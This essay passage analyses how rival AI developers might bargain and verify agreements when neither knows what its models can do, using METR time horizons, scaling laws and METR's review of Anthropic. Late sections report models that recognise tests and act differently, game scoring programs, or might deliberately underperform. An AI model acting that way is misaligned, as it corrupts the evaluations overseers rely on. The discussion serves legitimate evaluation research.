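It is also hard to define what counts as a test. A company that sells access to a model sees what customers do with it every day, and its engineers learn about the model while fixing faults. Rivals' promises to stay ignorant are most credible for abilities that a developer could not discover by accident, such as the ability to write pathogen-making instructions that work in a real laboratory. Even if an inspection succeeds, the rivals learn only that both are still ignorant about the ability.

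### Agreements that depend on later findings

Rivals can agree on what each will do once they know more, instead of promising not to look. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific step if a specific finding appears, for example to delay a model's release if tests show that it can help a novice build a weapon. Inspectors or a laboratory the rivals have agreed on check whether the finding has appeared, and afterwards whether the developer has kept its promise.

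These commitments can suit rivals with different priors. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A's next model will be dangerous, while A puts the chance at 10%. A would lose 0.2 of the good in dispute by pausing. It may refuse to pause now, but it would expect to lose just 0.02 by promising to pause only if the model proves dangerous. B would then get a pause if the model is dangerous, which is the case it fears. The two sides must agree on a test, but they can make this deal without first settling their disagreement about the risk.

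Under Pachocki's proposal, parts of which Manheim quotes, developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit on loss and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The trigger is a quantity that developers already measure, but nobody knows which abilities models would have beyond that limit.

If an ability triggers the agreement's requirements, the agreement needs a margin for measurement error. Suppose two developers want to keep any model with a time horizon above 100 hours inside the company until outsiders have reviewed its safeguards. Their test gives a result within a factor of two of the true figure 95% of the time, and is as likely to be too high as too low. Van der Vink and Paine give the same accuracy for early American estimates of Soviet explosions. If a measured time horizon of 100 hours triggers the review,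 a model whose true time horizon is exactly 100 hours goes unreviewed half the time. If the threshold is 50 hours, the same model goes unreviewed only one time in 40.

The margin makes false alarms more common. A model with a true time horizon of 50 hours now has an even chance of going to review. If time horizons double every six months, the lower trigger also takes effect about six months earlier than it would need to with a perfect test.

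| Test is within this factor of the truth 95% of the time | Trigger that misses a 100-hour model one time in 40 | How much earlier the trigger takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67 hours | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 50 hours | 6 months |
| 5.5 | 18 hours | 15 months |

The last row roughly matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, where the upper end of the confidence interval was 5.5 times the central figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure, so margins may also grow.

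Using several methods can shrink the margin. Van der Vink and Paine show that if each method has an independent error of a factor of two, combining two reduces the error to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three to about 1.5. But combining methods does not reduce an error they all share, such as the wrong correction for Kazakhstan's rock. Poor elicitation is a shared error, because it makes every test score too low. If better elicitation could double the measured time horizon, the developers in the example would have to halve the trigger again, to 25 hours.

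A developer also has more control over its test result than a country has over the seismic waves from a bomb. American officials warned Congress that a 300-kiloton Soviet test might be measured at only 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine reply that this would happen at most one time in 40, and that the same test was just as likely to be measured at more than 600, so a country that wanted to cheat could not rely on a low reading. But an AI developer that wanted to stay below a trigger could put little effort into elicitation. That is a reason to have outsiders do that work, or at least check it.

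The two countries in the nuclear treaty allowed each other one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the limit a year, because weapon designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be. An AI agreement could similarly let a developer repeat a test if the first result was only just above the trigger.

Whatever the margin, the agreement's requirements after each possible finding must still leave both sides better off than a conflict would, or one side will abandon the agreement.

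### What an AI inspector could add

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that two rivals both trust could evaluate their models. It could spend weeks testing them, report only the kind of answer the rivals had agreed on in advance, and then be erased along with everything it had seen. Erasing it would protect company secrets, which a human inspector could not easily forget. The two authors caution that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

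An inspector could limit its report to warn developers of a danger while preserving some of their useful ignorance about who is ahead. An ordinary test reveals both the danger and who is ahead. Suppose two developers each have a model with an independent 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the inspector reports only whether at least one model has it. If the answer is yes, each developer puts the chance at 2/3 for both its own model and its rival's. Both then have a strong reason to add safeguards, but neither has learned that it is ahead. This fails if one developer already knows whether its own model has the ability, because a developer that knows its model lacks the ability can infer that its rival's model has it.

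The rivals would first have to trust the inspector, which one of them might have built. They could test it on models whose abilities both already knew. Even an honest inspector might be too weak to draw out everything a more capable model can do.

An AI inspector could search every document in a company far faster than a human team, but it would find only what somebody had already written down. The model's weights determine what it can do, but nobody can yet read a full list of its abilities from them, so the inspector would still have to test the model.

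Asking the model itself is no substitute. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that recent models underestimate their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Variengien then gave models web access and let them write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when models worked out when their training data ended and assumed they were models released after that date. Variengien describes these as quick experiments and suggests that models may judge themselves by what they have read about older models.

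Models can also overestimate their abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan and two colleagues (2025) report that models were too confident of succeeding at tasks. Several became more overconfident during multi-step tasks, and only some improved after experiencing failure. An inspector therefore cannot correct a model's estimate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In *LLM Introspection*, Derek Shiller (2026) reviews a year of research on one way of testing whether models can observe their own internal states. He concludes that the results are "fairly messy" and that other explanations weaken the case that models have this ability.

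### Tests that make models stronger

Unlike counting chips, thorough testing could increase the strength it is supposed to measure, because a developer that watches the elicitation may learn methods that get the same performance in ordinary use. If both developers watched, both could move faster.

There is some evidence that companies take this danger seriously. Anthropic removed material that it thought "could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The material concerned Anthropic's research in general, so its removal only indirectly supports the worry about elicitation methods.

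Rivals could keep the methods secret by having an outside team or an AI inspector do the elicitation in a sealed facility, report only the score, and delete any improved version of the model. But a developer that cannot see the methods has trouble judging whether the testers worked equally hard on both models, and one whose model scored badly might reasonably suspect that they had not. Each rival could send a few specialists to watch under strict secrecy, but the specialists would remember the methods they saw.

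The score can be useful even without the methods, because a developer that learns its model can do something unexpected has a good reason to look for a way to make it do so reliably. This adds little for abilities that customers pay for, since the developer would be looking anyway. The objection is stronger for abilities with no commercial use, such as help with weapons. Testers could stop testing those abilities as soon as a model reached the agreed trigger, which would be enough to carry out an if-then commitment without finding out how much more the model could do.

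## What developers know about their own models

The four views all assume that AI developers lack important facts about their own models. If developers could forecast and measure their models well, rivals would face only the ordinary problem of private information, which an inspector could solve by reading the developers' files. The evidence supports the assumption for only some kinds of fact. Developers accurately predict some broad quantities, but they are much worse at predicting which particular things a model will be able to do. Testing the finished model resolves less of that uncertainty than one might expect.

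### What small models reveal about large ones

Over a wide range of model sizes, pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, has followed a curve of the form

L = E + a/C^α,

where C is the computing power that goes into training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and α are constants that developers estimate from small models. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing removes about 11% of the loss above E. A company can train a few cheap models, fit the curve, and read off the loss that a run a thousand times larger should reach.

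Developers cannot tell from the loss curve which tasks a model will be able to do, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose an ability matters for one word in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those words by 3. The average loss then falls by only 0.0003. If the average were falling by 0.02 a year, the new ability would look like less than a week of ordinary progress.

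Useful tasks also tend to take many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, its chance of success is its accuracy on a single step raised to the hundredth power.

| Error rate on each step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

The error rate falls by the same factor from each row to the next, but someone who counted only finished tasks would see no progress and then a sudden jump. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which improves their chances of finishing a task, but forecasters then have to predict that ability too.

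OpenAI tried both kinds of forecast with GPT-4. Its March 2023 technical report describes an accurate prediction of the model's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also successfully forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It had to leave out problems that the smaller models never solved, because it could not extrapolate from a success rate of zero. The report also warned that trends can reverse. Earlier models had done worse as they grew on Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew at the time, but GPT-4 did better.

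Researchers have disagreed about how common sudden jumps in ability are. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was often responsible. For example, a test that requires an exact answer gives no credit to a model that gets most of the digits of a sum right. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, and the improvement usually looked smooth when scores gave partial credit.

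That explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but they still matter in bargaining between rivals, where the finished task is usually what counts. A cyberattack that is only mostly complete may be worth nothing to the attacker. Partial scores also help only if somebody has devised one for the ability before it appears.

Later studies found the same contrast between averages and single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how well one could forecast the results of training with ten times more computing power. Forecasts of the average score on a collection of hard tasks were off by 6 percentage points, while forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results and found that performance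 on a task followed a simple, predictable curve in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

A developer can therefore tell its negotiators roughly how good its next model will be on average, but much less about whether the model will be able to break into a rival's data centre.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are a useful check because several people published numerical forecasts in advance. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but there was no great jump. METR's central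 estimates passed 8 hours about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which would have taken the record to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Growth had perhaps sped up, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a record below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

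Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, although the model had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

The 12-hour figure was a weak reason to change one's mind, since the lower end of its confidence interval was close to the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take it literally and looked at the individual tasks. The collection included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably.

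*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is at the edge of the range to which Cotra had given a 60% chance in January, and well above her median. Her second guess is harder to score because METR had changed its tasks by then, and in March she already doubted whether her colleagues could build tests long enough to settle the matter.

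Neither error was large when measured in time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the difference between 24 and 40 hours is less than three months of progress. That could still matter a good deal to a rival deciding whether it has time to negotiate.

The pace has been easier to predict. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, reported that time horizons had lately been doubling every 3.5 months and sketched a scenario in which they would return to the older rate of one doubling every seven months by the end of the year. Ten months later, the rate had barely changed, so anyone who extended the recent trend did well. The choice of trend mattered because a horizon grows about elevenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.5 months, but only a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven.

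Checks on METR's method support this distinction between pace and level. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even where few people attempted it or none succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a writer called ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with those uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

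An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not affect the estimated growth rate, because the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. The estimate would be wrong if the error grew with task difficulty. For instance, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them sooner. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, the horizons of recent models would be too low, and growth would have been even faster than METR estimates.

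Equal percentage increases in AI time horizons may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumed that every doubling required the same effort would have underestimated how quickly systems would cover the first range and might have overestimated how quickly they would cover the second.

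Combined indices are similarly regular, with exceptions. Anthropic scores its own models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and for some time the scores rose in a nearly straight line. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored well above that line. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored in line with the earlier trend.

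An index also averages strengths that differ between models. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it on software, 164 to 167. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record. Which developer was ahead therefore depended on which capability a rival had reason to fear.

Even a single time horizon hides much of this variety. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Nobody, including OpenAI, could have told from its horizon of a little over two hours which group a particular two-hour task belonged to.

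When developers look ahead, they know most about the loss, the average score on large collections of tests, and the recent rate of growth. The last two are largely public, so rivals bargaining over a general lead, such as one measured in months of progress, could start from figures that both had reason to believe. They would have much less information if they were bargaining over one dangerous ability.

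### An ability that nobody trained for

Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a particular ability advancing faster than the general trend. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on computer security tasks. Its skill in that field came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous action.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as "a step-change over previous frontier models". An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a software flaw. Earlier models could also find flaws, but Anthropic was most worried that, in its internal tests, Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations,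 many of them responsible for widely used software.

Two of Anthropic's results show that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much more at some tasks than at others. On a test of reproducing known flaws in real programs, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. On a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, the success rate rose from about 1% to 72%. Someone who had followed only the first test would have predicted a modest improvement. But exploits usually require several steps to succeed in a row, so a larger jump would be expected, because small gains in reliability at each step can produce a large gain overall.

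Anthropic may have foreseen this skill even if it did not plan it. People who build models that write better code can guess that the models will also get better at attacking code, and the company had tests ready. But it is hard to find a forecast of how large the jump would be, and Cheng and colleagues trace their concern to what the finished model did in testing.

The case also bears on which agreements between rival developers would be useful, because an agreement not to train models for cyberattack would have permitted everything Anthropic did.

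### How little a failed test proves

Once a model exists, its developer can test its abilities instead of forecasting them. A success shows that the model can do the task, provided it did not cheat, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task on that occasion, with those tools and instructions.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model fails all six attempts that METR allows at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, because a model with that rate would fail six times in a row about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the rate could still be nearly 3% after 100 straight failures. At that rate, someone who can make a thousand attempts and needs only one success would almost certainly get it.

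More attempts narrow this gap, but they do not help if every attempt has the same handicap. The resulting elicitation gap can be very large. An EconoTimes article (2026) describes two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got 62.7% with its standard software for connecting models to the puzzles and 99.9% with other software, which it calls a Provider Adapter. The lower score came with the model's reasoning effort at its maximum, so extra thinking had not made up for the less suitable software.

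A small amount of further training can have as large an effect. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The score rose to 17 when they also made the model continue reasoning at points where it would have stopped.

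DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a larger experiment in January 2025. The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by rewarding correct answers. The model's average score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The trained model scored 86.7% when DeepSeek used its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem.

| Model and test | What changed | Before | After |
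|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Software connecting the model to the test | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | Training on 1,000 worked examples | 27% | 50% |
| The same model after that training | Longer reasoning | 50% | 57% |
| DeepSeek's base model, AIME 2024 | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| The same model after that training | A vote among 64 answers | 71.0% | 86.7% |

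Not all of these gains reflect abilities the original models already had. The worked examples in *s1* came from a stronger Google model, and DeepSeek's training was long enough to have created new abilities as well as drawing out existing ones. The line between the two is disputed, as covered in the earlier discussion of elicitation, but it often matters little to a rival. If someone can use seven chip-hours to nearly double a model's score, the original score was a poor guide to what the model's owner would soon have.

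The software result is harder to explain away because the model did not change. A developer that saw only the 62.7% would have believed that its model failed on more than a third of the test, when the real figure was about one in a thousand. If a rival's model then scored 80% with software that suited it, both developers would wrongly believe that the rival was ahead, even though each had an accurate score for its own model.

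Test results can also be too high, because a model may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such cases automatically and by hand, has several people review the suspicious ones, and checks whether the model ran out of its computing allowance. A result can be treated as a lower bound only after these checks, and evaluators have limited time for them before the next release. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not attempt one for every notable model. On one date in 2026, it had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

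### When the tests become too easy

Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can separate two models only if it contains tasks that at least one of them fails. Developers are running out of tasks that their models fail. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. A later model could be far better at writing exploits and still get the same score on ExploitBench.

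A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It has no maximum score, but to estimate it precisely METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. METR had too few longer tasks for Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

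A rough calculation shows how having few tasks produces such a range. Suppose there are 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and a model's true success rate on them is 50%. By chance alone, its measured rate could be 22 percentage points too high or too low. If success falls by 10 points each time task length doubles, that error would shift the estimated horizon by more than two doublings, or a factor of about 4.6 in either direction.

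The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the estimated time horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Either revision could change the order of two closely matched models.

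The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues did so for METR's update of 20 November 2026. But timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 200 hours would require 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's full-time work. Faisal reports that the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates, so the upper end of the scale, where the strongest models now are, depends on people's opinions about how long the work would take.

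METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests that METR's researchers might use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

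These abilities matter a great deal to a rival, since a model that could choose promising research directions might speed up everything else its developer does. They are also the hardest to measure. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research idea was good, and they may disagree or not know for months. Matt Putz of METR, whom Faisal quotes, said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The new collection includes few of them, and Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish.

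In the November update, models improved about as fast as the trend predicted on tasks with checkable answers. They also improved over the year on work that calls for judgement, but METR could not say at what rate. It is also unclear how well any of these scores reflects performance in ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial in which even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees.

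### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly identify a situation as a test, and some behave differently when they do, which makes a test result weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. METR's *Notes* for November 2026 describe a study of 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were getting better at distinguishing the two kinds, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

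The effect can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A likely explanation is that models guess a test's purpose and act on that guess.

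A developer cannot correct for this error without knowing its direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treats a situation as a test but gives little idea of how much this changes its behaviour.

Most of this evidence is about how models behave, and only indirectly about what they can do. When a model fails to write a working exploit in a test, it is usually because the model lacks the ability or the testers gave it poor tools. But a model could also score low by deliberately underperforming, and more careful prompting might not fix that.

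### Deciding without an answer

Developers have to release models before they have settled such questions. In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model needed stricter protection if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one.

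Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4, though it wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Under the ordinary standard, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. The stricter standard had to withstand sophisticated attackers without the resources of a state. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun to prepare the new measures in advance. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but Anthropic thought that models in the near future might.

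OpenAI made a similar decision that July when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, with the safeguards it reserves for systems with a high level of biological ability. In the accompanying report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

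Both companies could justify safeguards without believing the danger was likely. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do 1,000 units of expected damage. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than 1 in 1,000. Tests would have to be extremely convincing to push a reasonable estimate below that figure, and tests that can establish only a lower bound on ability are rarely that convincing.

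A sceptic could object that a company advertises its product by calling it too powerful for ordinary safeguards, and that it may have known more than it disclosed. The safeguards were some evidence of sincerity, since they took work to build and can block harmless questions from paying customers, but a company might accept those drawbacks for the publicity. Stronger evidence is that two competitors, using separate tests, reported within a few months of each other that they could not rule out the danger, and that *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the same pattern at several companies.

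Developers' uncertainty about weapons capabilities has since extended to AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of the company's junior researchers. As with Opus 4.5, it added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Two weeks later, it replaced its policy with one under which it publishes reports quantifying the risk from all its deployed models. By November, when METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, both the outside reviewers and the company's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

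## Whether developers know more than outsiders

A developer that is unsure what its models can do may still know far more than its rivals. It can test models it has not released, it knows what data and computing power went into them, and it can watch its own staff use them. In Fearon's model, bargaining can fail whenever one side knows more than the other, even if the better-informed side is far from certain. If developers have enough private knowledge, much of their rivals' uncertainty is not shared, and an inspector could remove it.

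### How much more a developer has to know

In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is 0.7 if its system is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If A secretly knows which it is, B makes a low offer and they fight half the time. Suppose instead that A secretly runs the earlier rough test, which is right three times in four. A's chance of winning is then 0.6 after a good result and 0.4 after a bad one, so A expects either 0.5 or 0.3 from fighting.

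B can offer 0.5, which A always accepts, and keep 0.5. B can also offer 0.3. A accepts this after a bad test result, leaving B with 0.7, but fights after a good one, leaving B with 0.3. The lower offer is therefore also worth 0.5 to B on average. If the test were any less accurate, B would do better by offering 0.5, and there would be no war.

More generally, when the two results are equally likely, B risks war only if the gap between A's two possible estimates is larger than the sides' combined losses from fighting. (Here the gap and the combined losses are both 0.2.) The danger depends on how far the secret evidence could move A's estimate. A developer that learns little from its private tests is not much of a problem for its rivals, however many tests it has run.

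### What outsiders miss

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used public figures in July to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagreed.

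Even if Kwa was right, models need not improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simplified account in which models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double without faster growth in computing power. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed at which methods improve rises with the square root of the increase in labour, at least before good ideas become harder to find.

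On these assumptions, doubling researchers' output makes methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and raises the overall rate of progress by only 20% to 30%. Kwa's figure was a minimum, so the true speed-up could have been much larger, but an outsider could not have inferred that from the code count. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

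Test scores of released models were not decisive either. Mowshowitz points out that they are consistent with Anthropic's progress jumping once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continuing at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models do not fit that pattern, and they raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

A rival would care a great deal whether a developer had made a single jump or was now progressing faster. A developer that makes a single jump worth six months of progress and then returns to its old pace is still six months ahead a year later, while one that continues at twice the old pace gains another twelve months every year. An outsider might also suspect that the jump came from an unusually large training run, which the developer could not keep scaling up.

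Outsiders also get their information late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, external testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer's staff might have been using earlier versions for a long time, perhaps to help build the next model.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings, because people inside the companies had long been warning that progress was very fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, considered the findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. The outside assessment apparently persuaded people whom the companies' own statements had not, as one would expect from Fearon's account of private information.

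### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn from a developer's private evidence. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

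*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models and learned when each had become available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. It also saw the company's forecasts for a future model. However, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

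Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and the results are easy to grade. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies across the tests, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

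When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Progress in one year, in months at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24 (16 to 36) |
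| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Index, all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this figure substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

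Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is close to her rough estimate of the increase in labour needed to keep progress at twice its old rate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

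Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. According to METR, much of this material had "multiple plausible interpretations", and neither METR's staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

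Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company may gain from looking unsure, because vague statements commit it to little, so the private version of Anthropic's August risk report is better evidence that the uncertainty was genuine.

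### The factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

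According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its August report, but was less confident because its best task-based tests had become too easy. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

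METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

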